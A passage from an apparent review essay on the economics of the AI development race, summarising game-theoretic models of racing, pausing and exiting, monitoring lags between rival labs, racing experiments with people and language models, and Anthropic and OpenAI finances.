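The more important assumption is that the rival will deploy if the developer does not. If neither deploys, each gets 0, which is far better than −130. When deployment has a negative expected value, a developer confident that its rival will hold back will also hold back, so Tan's numbers describe a coordination game. He acknowledges that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found stable cooperation when the harm from misaligned AI exceeded the advantage of moving first. He replies that they modelled the choice before a race begins, while he models a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. He may be right about the present race, but his algebra does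 not establish that rivals behave this way.

The same assumption lies behind Tan's prediction that smaller disasters, or "warning shots", would not end the race. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025), an earlier draft, argues that such a disaster might persuade everyone that a catastrophe would do more harm than they had thought, but that this harm cancels out of the calculation. The disaster could even make a developer speed up if it trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. A disaster would help only if it led governments to change the payoffs, for instance by making the leading developer liable or having it share the prize.

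The result is different in Fudenberg and Koh's model because developers can stop in response to each other. If an accident at t = 2 in the worked example convinced both developers that the hazard was twice what they had believed, their estimate would jump from 0.45 to 0.89. They stop at 0.8, so the race would end immediately. A warning shot can therefore end the race if it makes developers think catastrophe is more likely and each can see the other stop.

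### Waiting for a rival's mistakes

Competition can also make companies wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two companies that can each release a product now or test it first and release it later. An early release shows whether the product is safe, and the company can withdraw it if it is not. The products resemble each other, so one company's failure is evidence about the other's product. A company that releases a safe product first keeps more than half of the market when its rival arrives.

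Suppose that each product has a 55 percent chance of being unsafe, that a safe product earns 1 in each period and that an unsafe one costs its maker 1 in liability. Testing finds every fault, so the companies would jointly do best to test first. Releasing early and alone has an expected cost of 0.10 in the first period. With a moderate resemblance between the products (a correlation of 0.5), the result depends on how much of the market the first mover keeps:

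- At 90 percent, the advantage of going first is worth 0.13, and both companies release early.
- At 70 percent it is worth about 0.07, and each releases early only if it expects the other to. Two early releases split the customers and the liability, which halves each company's expected cost to 0.05.
- At 60 percent it is worth 0.03, and both companies test first.

Choi and colleagues call the middle case a race driven by the fear of missing out. It is another coordination game, and both companies would be better off in the equilibrium where they wait.

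When testing is less reliable and the products are nearly identical, the companies may wait too long instead. Suppose each product has a 60 percent chance of being unsafe and tests catch only three quarters of unsafe products. Suppose also that one company's release reveals exactly whether the other's product is safe, and that the first mover keeps 60 percent of the market. If one company released early, the two would together expect a profit of 0.20, compared with 0.14 if both waited. But the company that went first would expect only 0.04, less than the 0.07 it would get if both waited. Its rival would expect 0.16, because it could wait to see the result and enter only if the product proved safe. Each company therefore waits for the other to go first, and neither releases early.

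Choi and colleagues find that the companies' behaviour changes as the probability of an unsafe product rises, assuming equal weight on both periods and a liability equal to the profit from a safe product. At lower risk, the companies may race to release. At higher risk they may hold back too much, and at still higher risk neither would release early even if they could coordinate. A bigger first-mover advantage favours racing. More similar products make a race more likely where racing is the danger, and generally make excessive waiting more likely where that is the danger.

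These results apply to failures that a company can survive and correct. Choi and colleagues' reason to wait, that a developer can learn from a rival's mistake, disappears in the case Tan studies, where the mistake kills everyone. "Too long" here means longer than would maximise the companies' joint profit. If an unsafe product would do society far more damage than its maker has to pay for, it is usually best for society that neither company releases early, so the wish to let a rival go first benefits the public.

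## Measuring how much competition speeds development up

Rivals affect how fast a developer goes as well as how far, and faster development leaves less time for safety research. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, measures the effect on speed in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which compares three competing labs with the same labs under a rule that sets one speed for all of them.

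### The takeoff period

The model covers the takeoff period, which begins with AI that automates software engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power, or compute, among research that makes AI more capable, safety research and serving customers. Compute doubles every six months whatever the labs do. The speed of progress is proportional to the square root of the compute used for capability research, so doubling the speed takes four times as much compute. Progress also speeds up as AI improves, because AI helps with the research.

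A lab at full speed puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research and 5 percent into safety, and the takeoff period lasts 18 months. With a research share of x instead, the length T in months follows from

2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(50%/x)

Halving the share to 25 percent delays the end by only four months, from 18 months to 22, because a slower lab has more compute when it reaches each later stage.

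State risk and step risk each make up half of the hazard at full speed. Three quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the capability scale, which a lab at full speed crosses in the last three months. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the hazard of every later AI system. A year of this research at the 5 percent share cuts that hazard by 64 percent, so going slower usually makes the takeoff safer in this model.

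Gan's main inputs are judgments rather than measurements. They come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which judged that three companies at full speed would need 18 months and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. The group also judged that the risk would fall to about 40 percent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan uses the 40 percent figure to set how much safety research helps, assuming that these rules work like a 12-month pause at the start.

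The remaining unknown is how much a lab gains from a head start. Gan chooses the value that makes racing labs settle on the 50 percent research share. The speed and danger of the race are therefore assumptions, and the model calculates how much slower and safer the same labs would be without the race.

### What a common rule would change

The winning lab receives half of the industry's total value at the end of the takeoff period, and the labs share the other half equally. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08, so a lab that finishes a year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with one in three if all three finish together. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all the labs.

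The common rule sets the research share that maximises the labs' combined expected value. It cuts the share from 50 percent to 0.06 percent, which lengthens the takeoff period from 18 to 69 months and lowers the risk from 75 percent to about 6 percent. This is the best common speed only for the labs, because the calculation leaves out customers and everyone else who would lose from a catastrophe.

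The cut has to be this deep because compute keeps growing. After 69 months of doubling every six months, the labs would have about 2,900 times as much compute as at the start, while using almost none of it for capability research. Investors probably would not keep paying for this. If compute grew more slowly, a much smaller cut would produce the same delay.

Most of the benefit also depends on waiting for years. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff period by no more than 12 months, the best research share would be 7.7 percent and the risk would still be 47 percent. Halving the value of a head start, without any rule on speed, would lower the risk nearly as much. The labs would then choose a research share of 8 percent, finish in 29 months and face a 49 percent risk.

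Competition also offsets part of any improvement in safety. If every lab had to put 25 percent of its compute into safety research, the risk under a common rule would be 4.1 percent. Racing labs would respond by raising capability research to 75 percent of their compute, and their risk would fall only to 54 percent. Gan therefore expects the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but not speed, to leave the race as fast as before. However, a lab that split its compute this way would have none left for customers, which is possible only because the model gives labs no income from customers during the takeoff period. Real labs need that income, so they would probably speed up by less.

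### The contest and the hazard externality

A racing lab goes faster than the common rule because it wants the prize and because it ignores the hazard externality, which is the risk it creates for others. In this model, those others are only the rival labs.

At racing speed, a month's delay by all three labs would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.083. If only one lab waits, the hazard falls by a third of that, or 0.0275. The lab that waits loses 0.0025 of its expected value because its income arrives later, and another 0.025 because its chance of the prize falls. These losses equal the benefit, so the lab has no reason to change its speed. If all three wait together, they get the full reduction in hazard and their chances of the prize stay the same, so each loses only the 0.0025.

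The table shows how much a month's delay must lower the cumulative hazard before the labs accept it, and what follows from that:

| What affects the labs' choice | Reduction required | Research share | Takeoff period | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and externality (racing) | 0.083 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 0.028 | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Externality only | 0.0075 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
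| Neither (common rule) | 0.0025 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The contest adds 0.025 to a lab's loss from a month's delay, and the externality triples the total. Because the two effects multiply, the share of the risk attributed to each depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 percent to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing the externality first lowers the risk to 33 percent, which leaves 39 percent of the gap attributable to the contest. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65 percent.

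That average is a conventional way to divide an effect that mostly requires both causes. A regulator may find it more useful to know that removing either cause would eliminate more than half of the risk.

The division also depends on how dangerous the race is. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, the contest explains 69 percent of the gap when removed first and 20 percent when removed second, an average of 44 percent. When the risk is lower, a month's delay prevents less harm, so a weaker contest is enough to explain why labs don't wait. Below a risk of about 12 percent, the contest explains none of the gap, because impatience and the externality alone would push labs beyond the 50 percent share.

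In surveys of AI researchers, the median estimate of the probability of catastrophe is 5 to 10 percent. Gan points out that the probability for a takeoff at full speed should be higher than these general estimates. Even so, a developer that believes the danger is modest cannot easily attribute its speed to competition. If Amodei's 25 percent estimate were for a race at full speed, more of the excess risk in the model would, on average, come from the harm that labs do to each other than from the prize.

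### Publishing every finding

Full open publication would remove both causes without limiting speed. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and the contest would disappear. Each lab's research would also move all the labs forward together. If a lab slowed down, its benefit from the lower hazard, relative to its loss from the delay, would then be the same as the industry's under a common rule. Total research effort would fall to its level under that rule.

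Gan presents this as an ideal case. A lab that delays publication keeps its head start for the length of the delay, and a lab that keeps some research private has a reason to speed up again. The model omits foreign rivals, who would also read the findings. It also covers only the danger that AI escapes its developers' control, not the possibility that open publication might help people misuse the technology.

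### More labs

In Gan's model, a single lab would choose the same speed as under the common rule. Adding a second lab raises the research share to 11 percent and the risk from 6 percent to 53 percent. The risk is 75 percent with three labs and 81 percent with four or five. By that point, each lab puts everything except its safety share into capability research. Each new lab adds a rival to take the prize from and reduces the part of the total hazard that any one lab can control.

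These figures assume that adding labs does not make a race at a given speed more dangerous, so the increase comes entirely from incentives. Gan also tests the case where each lab adds its own fixed amount of hazard. With more than three labs, each may then do less research, but the total risk still rises with every lab added, up to the five tested.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reaches a different result. In its model, several players compete for a prize through an unsafe activity, and all of them are in danger if the activity passes an unknown threshold. The danger arises only when there are at least two competitors, but adding more makes the competition less reckless. In both models the second competitor creates the problem, but the models differ on the effect of later ones. The case for keeping new labs out of an industry that already has several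 is therefore weaker than the case against starting a race.

### Speed and safety from the same budget

Polborn also worked on the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which extra firms do increase the danger. The firms in that model share a fixed pool of resources, whereas each new lab in Gan's model brings its own compute.

In their model, whether richer firms are safer also depends on the critical number of firms above which all of them race at an expected loss. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. Below the critical number, they also lower the risk of doom when AGI arrives, because firms spend part of the extra money on safety, but above it they raise that risk. Restricting access to chips could therefore backfire in an industry with few firms, since they might spend less on safety. In an article from the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris,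 2026), Wioletta Dziuda, one of the authors, suggests that governments limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they can afford both safety and progress. To choose between restricting chips and supporting firms, a government would first have to know whether the industry is above or below the critical number.

The model also gives a selfish reason for AI leaders to ask for regulation while investing billions in development. A rule that binds every firm reduces the pressure on each to sacrifice safety to keep up. A leader can therefore ask for regulation and keep racing until it arrives, so the request does not show that the company would slow down on its own.

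### Racing experiments with people

Direct evidence on how competition affects safety is scarce. Tan cites the closure of safety teams at major labs as a sign that companies are cutting safety work to go faster. But a company can close a team for other reasons, and researchers can't observe how the same company would have developed AI without rivals.

A controlled game avoids some of these difficulties. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the study. Participants played in pairs, each playing a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit for the round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If their choices differed,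 the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the proportion of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

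In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose Safe would each earn 59 units. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect 61 units if the maximum risk was 10 percent, 27 if it was 60 percent and 7 if it was 90 percent. Yet even at 90 percent, a player who chose Unsafe just once against a rival who always chose Safe would gain a small lead, win the race and earn an expected 99 units.

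People chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent, although the researchers had predicted they would be more careful at 90 percent. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, which chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. Each person's appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, did not predict their choices in the race.

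The rival's last choice was a better predictor. The odds that a player chose Unsafe more than doubled after the rival had chosen it. Players were also more likely to choose Unsafe when they were behind, which gives the study its title, but the evidence for this is weak. The effect appears after rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, and it is statistically significant only if the analysis also accounts for each player's first choice. In a simpler analysis of all rounds, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, though this could be chance. The researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance and describe them as associations, not proof of cause.

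The game is most informative about individual motives. It suggests that people without a taste for danger also take risks in a race, and that visible corner-cutting spreads from one competitor to another. It cannot show how much competition increases risk-taking, because every participant had a rival. It also leaves out the hazard externality, because only a winner could suffer the setback, whereas a catastrophe caused by AI would harm the losers too. Finally, participants played as individuals for a few pounds, with no board, regulator or safety team to answer to.

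### The same race between language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play this game, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

People differed widely in how they played, while most of the models kept to a narrow range of behaviour. A statistical method sorted the games into eleven common patterns of play. People's games covered all eleven, while those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 fell into only two. It chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent, so hardly any of its games were close to its average rate of 33 percent.

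Instructions affected the models far more than personality affected people. Changing the description of a company's executive from very cautious to very fond of risk raised a model's rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. A company that used a model to advise on such decisions could therefore get whichever answer its instructions favoured.

With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. Neither shows the steady rise with the number of labs that Gan's model predicts, but this is a poor test of the prediction because the payoffs also changed with the number of players.

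A model can also make plausible moves without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues found that one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time. Its rate of Unsafe choices changed by as much as 34 percentage points when the researchers put the same rules in a different story. The larger models may understand the game better, but the researchers did not give them this test.

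The results for people are also a reason for caution about the economic models. Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population in which the more profitable strategies spread. When the pressure towards profitable strategies is strong, the simulation predicts Unsafe choices 99 percent of the time if the maximum risk is 10 percent, 98 percent if it is 60 percent and 2 percent if it is 90 percent. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time, and a simulation with much more random behaviour fits their choices better. If executives behave similarly, a race may continue well past the point where slowing down would be more profitable for everyone.

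## Deciding whether to stop or slow down first

If two developers can see each other's every move, both stop no later than the ceiling. In practice, a developer may learn late that a rival has stopped, and may doubt that the rival ever would. The developer that stops or slows down first then falls behind and remains exposed to the danger until the others follow. How much this hurts the developer also depends on whether it leaves the race or slows down in a way it can reverse.

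### Stopping for good when rivals learn late

The monitoring lag is the time it takes rivals to learn that a developer has changed course. Fudenberg and Koh add a random lag to their model of exit. News that a rival has stopped is always true, but a developer that has heard nothing can't tell whether the rival is still racing or has just stopped.

Suppose that each unit of a developer's own progress raises its profit by about 10 percent, and each unit of its rival's progress lowers it by about 10 percent. The discount rate is 0.1 and the hazard is a constant 0.2. Because the hazard is larger than the gain from progress, each developer would stop at once if it knew that the other had stopped. If both race, the two effects on profit cancel out, so they run the danger for nothing. For each unit of current profit, the possible outcomes are worth:

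- both stop now: 1/0.1 = 10
- both race for ever: 1/(0.1 + 0.2) = 3.33
- one stops and the other never notices: 1/(0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 2.5

The last line has an extra 0.1 because the racing rival keeps eroding the stopped developer's income. If the rival does eventually notice, it stops too, and the first developer's remaining income is safe from then on. With a mean lag of L, the chance per unit of time that the news arrives is 1/L, so the value V of stopping first satisfies

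(0.4 + 1/L)V = 1 + 10/L, which gives V = (L + 10)/(0.4L + 1)

Stopping first beats endless racing if

(L + 10)/(0.4L + 1) > 1/0.3

0.3L + 3 > 0.4L + 1

L < 20

At a hazard of 0.12, the same steps give 0.22L + 2.2 > 0.32L + 1, or L < 12. In general, if α is the effect of a developer's own progress, β the effect of its rival's, λ the hazard and r the discount rate, the condition is

L < (λ − α + β)/(rα)

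Stopping first is easier to justify when the technology is more dangerous, because endless racing is then worth less. Patience also matters, because a developer that stops first gives up ground now for a safe income later, although patience made no difference to where a lone developer stops. Raising the discount rate from 0.1 to 1 would lower the limit at a hazard of 0.2 from 20 to 2.

When the lag exceeds the limit, racing forever is an equilibrium that makes the catastrophe certain, although the developers could also settle on stopping together. When the lag is shorter than the limit, every equilibrium ends the race in finite time. The lag is likely to be shorter if the developers are patient. If the time unit is a year, for example, a limit of 20 means that a rival could take two decades to notice an exit, and no AI company could hide one for that long. The lag therefore does little to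 explain an endless race between developers that trust each other to respond, but it does more to explain why a race lasts longer than either of them wants.

### Waiting for the other to give in

Even when stopping first is better than endless racing, stopping second is better still. The result is a war of attrition, in which each side bears a cost while it waits for the other to give in. At a hazard of 0.2, the formulas give:

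| Mean lag | Value of stopping first | Value of stopping second | Longest wait worth making |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 7.9 | 9.2 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.1 |

The last column shows the longest a developer would keep racing if it were certain that its rival would then stop. With a mean lag of 5, it would race for 3.1 time units, during which the chance of catastrophe is 46 percent, even though both developers would be better off if they stopped at once and got a value of 10 each. With a mean lag of 0.1, it would stop soon enough that the chance is only 2 percent. When news arrives faster, a developer gains less by outlasting its rival but loses as much as before from each moment that both keep racing.

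Fudenberg and Koh prove that, with fast enough monitoring, the frontier overshoots the ceiling on average by at most an amount roughly proportional to the mean lag. This bound is loose at moderate monitoring speeds. With the numbers above, it applies only when the mean lag is below about 0.3. The bound is 1.3 units at a lag of 0.1 and 0.09 units at a lag of 0.01.

Even a small overshoot can add a lot of risk, because it comes when the hazard is highest. In the earlier worked example with a contest, two developers that reach the ceiling have already faced a 78 percent chance of disaster. One more unit of progress would raise that to 92 percent.

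### A rival that might never stop

So far each developer has been sure that its rival would stop on hearing the news. Now suppose that the rival may be of a kind that never stops, which Fudenberg and Koh call "crazy". Such a rival could equally be a company whose leaders put the danger near zero. Trust is the probability that the rival is willing to stop, and its effect falls into three ranges:

- At low trust, every equilibrium is an endless race, even if both developers are in fact willing to stop.
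- At intermediate trust, willing developers may stop together on an agreed date, but nobody will stop first without one, so an endless race is also an equilibrium.
- At high trust, stopping first is worth the gamble, so an endless race is no longer an equilibrium.

Faster detection can do harm at first, because it makes cheating on an agreed stopping date less risky. A developer that doubts its rival can carry on past the date and stop only after confirming that the rival has stopped. When confirmation takes a long time, waiting for it is dangerous, so the developer may as well keep its word. Faster confirmation makes waiting tempting, and if both developers wait, neither stops.

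In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a developer's own progress has an effect of 0.5 on profit, its rival's progress has an effect of 0.25, the hazard is 1 and the discount rate is 0.1. With trust of about 8 percent, the gains and losses, each multiplied by its probability, are:

| Mean lag | Gain from keeping the date instead of checking first | Gain from stopping first instead of racing on | Loss if the rival never stops |
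|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

If the lag before a willing rival follows is 4, stopping on the agreed date is worth the risk. At a lag of 1, neither stopping on that date nor stopping first is worth it, and the race continues until the catastrophe. At a lag of 0.5, a developer will stop first without any agreement, because a willing rival would follow so soon. The thresholds are lags of about 2.3 and 0.56. A monitoring system that cut the lag from 3 to 1 would therefore destroy the only safe equilibrium, while one that cut it to 0.5 would create another, in which a developer stops first.

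In the example, faster detection does harm only if trust is between about 7 and 12 percent. If the hazard were 0.6 instead of 1, that range would be 34 to 42 percent, because stopping a less dangerous race takes more trust. This gives a regulator little reason to avoid better monitoring, but some reason to avoid half measures when the companies barely trust each other.

High trust does not guarantee that both developers will stop either. With a lag of 0.5 and trust of 50 percent, two willing developers have a less than 1 percent chance of racing for ever, but both are willing in only a quarter of cases. In the other cases, at least one never stops, which in this model makes the catastrophe certain whatever the other does. At 8 percent trust, just above the threshold for that lag, the proof does not rule out a 90 percent chance that even two willing developers race for ever.

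### Slowing down instead of stopping

In an appendix, Fudenberg and Koh drop the assumption that the hazard ends when development stops, and let it persist at the highest level reached. Stopping then only prevents the hazard from rising further, so developers have less reason to stop. In the earlier contest example, this change removes the ceiling, because the proportional gain from scaling is 0.8 when the two developers are level, while the benefit of preventing the rise never exceeds 0.4. A halt is worth more if safety work continues during it and can make the existing models safe.

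In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) build a second model around this possibility. Two developers each choose a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (the fastest possible), which they can change at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of institutions, rises by itself at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is a hazard only while the more capable developer is above the threshold, so it persists during a pause until the threshold catches up. Pacing means moving along the threshold at speed g.

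In the paper's example, a developer's own progress has an effect of 2 on its profit and its rival's progress an effect of 1. The discount rate is 3 and the safety speed is one half. If both pace, their profits grow at 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5 with no danger, which makes pacing worth

1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.40

for each unit of current profit. If both race, profits grow twice as fast, at 1, but with a hazard. The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the true hazard, which may rise with distance. When the effective hazard is 0.9, racing is worth

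1/(3 − 1 + 0.9) = 0.345

Both developers would therefore prefer to pace. Yet if each had to choose once and for all, neither would. With a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold, the payoffs are:

| | Rival always paces | Rival always races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer always paces | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Developer always races | 0.42 | 0.345 |

Whatever its rival does, a developer can expect more from racing than from pacing, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Pacing becomes possible because developers can watch each other and react. If one developer starts racing, its rival soon does too, so the first can expect 0.345 instead of the 0.42 it would get if the rival kept pacing. It would get more than 0.345 by continuing to pace.

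Two cutoffs separate the possible outcomes. Moving at full speed instead of at pace g adds 1 − g to a developer's speed. If both developers move at full speed, each one's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.5 in the example. If only one does, its profit grows faster by (1 − g)α, which is 1.0.

| Effective hazard | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing is an equilibrium, and lasting joint pacing is not |
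| 0.5 to 1.0 | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above 1.0 | Pacing is an equilibrium, and unconditional racing is not |

Below 0.5, racing is worth more to a developer than pacing, even if the rival races too. No threat can hold a developer to the slower speed, because the developer can guarantee itself the racing payoff whatever its rival does. In the comments under *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the post's author calls this "deadlock" and expects it at very low levels of risk. Because the developers don't share a wish to slow down, an agreement would have nothing to build on, and an outsider who thinks the danger to the public is large would have to change the developers' payoffs.

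Between the cutoffs, the outcome depends on what the developers expect each other to do. Two companies with the same technology and beliefs about risk could end up in either equilibrium, so their racing does not show that they prefer to race.

Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs. If the hazard is a constant 0.9, raising the safety speed from 0.5 to 0.6 would lower the upper cutoff to 0.8 and make unconditional racing unprofitable. Safety research would then reduce developers' incentive to race as well as the danger. The effect is weaker if the hazard starts at zero and grows with distance from the threshold, because faster safety progress also keeps racing developers closer to the threshold, where the hazard is lower. Racing can then remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capability.

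### When a lone slowdown works

Suppose one developer is on the safety threshold and its rival is 0.1 units behind. The leader slows to the pace of safety while the rival races to catch up, which takes 0.2 time units. Until then, the slowdown looks the same whatever the rival intends to do next. The slowdown is worth 0.370 to the leader if the rival then slows to the same pace, and 0.340 if the rival keeps racing and the leader has to race to keep up. Racing from the start is worth 0.345.

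If a rival is committed to racing, a leader that slows down alone gains a short period of safety but loses its lead, which leaves it slightly worse off. When the effective hazard is above 1.0, however, the safe period by itself is worth more than the lost ground, so the leader has no reason to race without a break, even against such a rival.

However, the leader risks only 0.005 to gain 0.025, so slowing down is worthwhile if there is more than about a one in six chance that the rival will join. The potential loss is small because a developer that misjudges its rival can speed up again.

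A larger lead makes slowing down first less attractive, because the rival takes longer to catch up and the leader gives up more. In the example, a leader on the threshold with a lead of more than about 0.29 units would rather race than slow down, even if its rival were sure to slow down too. At that lead, it earns about 2.4 times as much as its rival. A voluntary slowdown is therefore more likely between close rivals, and a company far behind is unlikely to persuade the leader to wait.

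Developers can also wait too long to pause. Under the pacing strategy, two evenly matched developers slightly above the threshold pause until safety catches up. If they are too far above it, they keep racing, because a long pause would sacrifice too much growth and leave them exposed in the meantime. With a constant hazard of 0.9, they reach this point after racing only about 0.12 time units past the threshold. If the hazard rises steadily from zero, as in the paper's example, they reach it after about 1.3 time units.

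### Hidden internal models

AI companies use models internally before releasing them, so a rival can see only the models a developer had some time ago. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a deployment lag, a fixed period during which a new model is invisible to the rival and brings neither profit nor danger.

A longer lag lets a developer that secretly starts racing build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. With a constant hazard of 0.9, joint pacing is an equilibrium only if the lag is below about 0.61 time units. A developer that raced in secret for that long would be 0.3 units ahead when its rival found out. Even if the rival then raced at full speed, the lead would keep the first developer's profits about 36 percent higher than if they had started the race even.

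The limit is much tighter when the danger is smaller:

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest deployment lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Any lag |

The example is not fitted to real companies, so these limits cannot be converted into months, but they show that secrecy matters most when the danger is barely large enough to make pacing worthwhile. A company that wants its rivals to pace therefore has a selfish reason to reveal its internal progress early, for instance to an outside evaluator working inside the company.

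In the pacing model, shorter lags always make pacing easier, whereas in the exit model faster detection could do harm. The results differ because nobody in the pacing model suspects the rival of being unable to slow down. If such suspicions are common, revealing internal models may not be enough.

The Hugging Face break-in involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so it is doubtful that hidden models are harmless. If unreleased models are dangerous, a developer that races in secret puts everyone at risk, including itself, before it gains anything from its lead. This danger should discourage cheating, but it also means that rivals who believe they are pacing safely may already be above the threshold.

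### Knowing how capable a rival is

Seeing that a rival has slowed down is different from knowing how capable it is. The draft on information hazards discussed earlier found that knowing rivals' capabilities can make a race safer when luck plays a large enough part. The published version, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), shows how large that part must be in a race between two states.

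In the article's main example, where capabilities range from 0 to 1.44, knowing each other's capabilities is more dangerous than knowing only one's own when a performance lead of 0.1 gives more than about a 65 percent chance of winning. Below that point, knowing each other's capabilities is safer. It is never more dangerous for states to know neither side's capability than to know only their own, because a state that cannot tell whether it is ahead doubts that cutting corners on safety is worthwhile.

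The danger grows if the loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster, as it could if every lab ran risky tests during the race. Each state's caution then slows it down just as much but reduces only its own part of the risk. If neither state knows its capability, both contribute equally to the risk, and losing is as bad as a disaster, then each chooses half as much safety as it would if only the winner's carelessness mattered. The exception is when the race was mild enough for full safety.

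Emery-Xu and colleagues give one historical case for each combination of secrecy and distance:

| | Rivals close together | Rivals far apart |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities secret | South Africa's nuclear weapons programme: no race | Missile race of the 1950s: dangerous race |
| Capabilities public | Space race: dangerous race | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: little racing |

In the missile race, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and could have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. The United States discovered its mistake in 1961, when it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. South Africa assembled its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 without provoking a race, because its rivals did not know how far along it was. These cases only illustrate the model, since each has other possible explanations. But the missile race shows that a state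 can race to catch up with a rival that is not ahead. AI companies and governments run the same risk when they guess at their rivals' hidden models.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that when rivals are only moderately hostile, the one behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a related result from the same research, in which a wider gap between rivals reduces the risk when hostility is low but increases it when hostility is high.

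### Where the two models may mislead

Both of Fudenberg and Koh's models have two developers, while the real frontier has at least four. Their results on late news and on trust do not cover larger groups, where a developer that stops or slows down first needs every rival to follow. If each of four rivals independently has a 90 percent chance of following, the chance that all four do is only 66 percent. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel and colleagues, 2026) studies a moratorium on superintelligence between two countries and acknowledges that two players are too few. It also leaves out uncertainty about how far ahead or behind each country is. Roussel and colleagues explain in *The Selfish Moratorium* that they too find racing is not always the best choice for a selfish player, so this conclusion does not rest on Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions alone.

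A more serious difficulty is the assumption that both developers know the hazard and agree on it. The pacing model also assumes that they agree on where the safety threshold is, but nobody can measure such a threshold for AI today. If one developer placed it higher than its rival did, it could sincerely believe it was pacing while the rival thought it was racing, and the rival might respond by racing too. In the model, the threshold also rises at the same speed whatever the developers do, but real safety research depends on their spending and sometimes on access to their newest models.

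In both models, developers care only about profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that developers who also cared about the losses to society would find pacing easier to sustain. So would executives who count their own deaths as a loss. But a leader who wants to be the one who builds superintelligence, or who thinks a rival's version would be far more dangerous, has more to lose by slowing down than the profits in these examples.

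## Estimating what continuing pays and what slowing or leaving costs

The models so far used invented profit figures. Anthropic provided real ones when it published its accounts before its stock-market listing on 19 November 2026. OpenAI is still private, so outsiders learn about its finances from leaks and from what it tells investors.

### What the two companies earn

The Anthropic figures below come from Financial Express's *Anthropic IPO prospectus* and Rai's *Anthropic IPO*. The OpenAI figures come from Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* and The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

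| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 | $4.6 billion | $13.1 billion |
| Operating loss in 2025 | $8.1 billion | $20.9 billion |
| Annualised revenue, October 2026 | $81 billion | $50 billion |
| Valuation | $1.5 trillion at listing | $1.25 trillion sought from investors |

Annualised revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Axios reported in October that Anthropic counts the full value of sales through cloud partners and that OpenAI's $50 billion figure does not include it. The gap between the two companies' revenues is therefore smaller than it looks.

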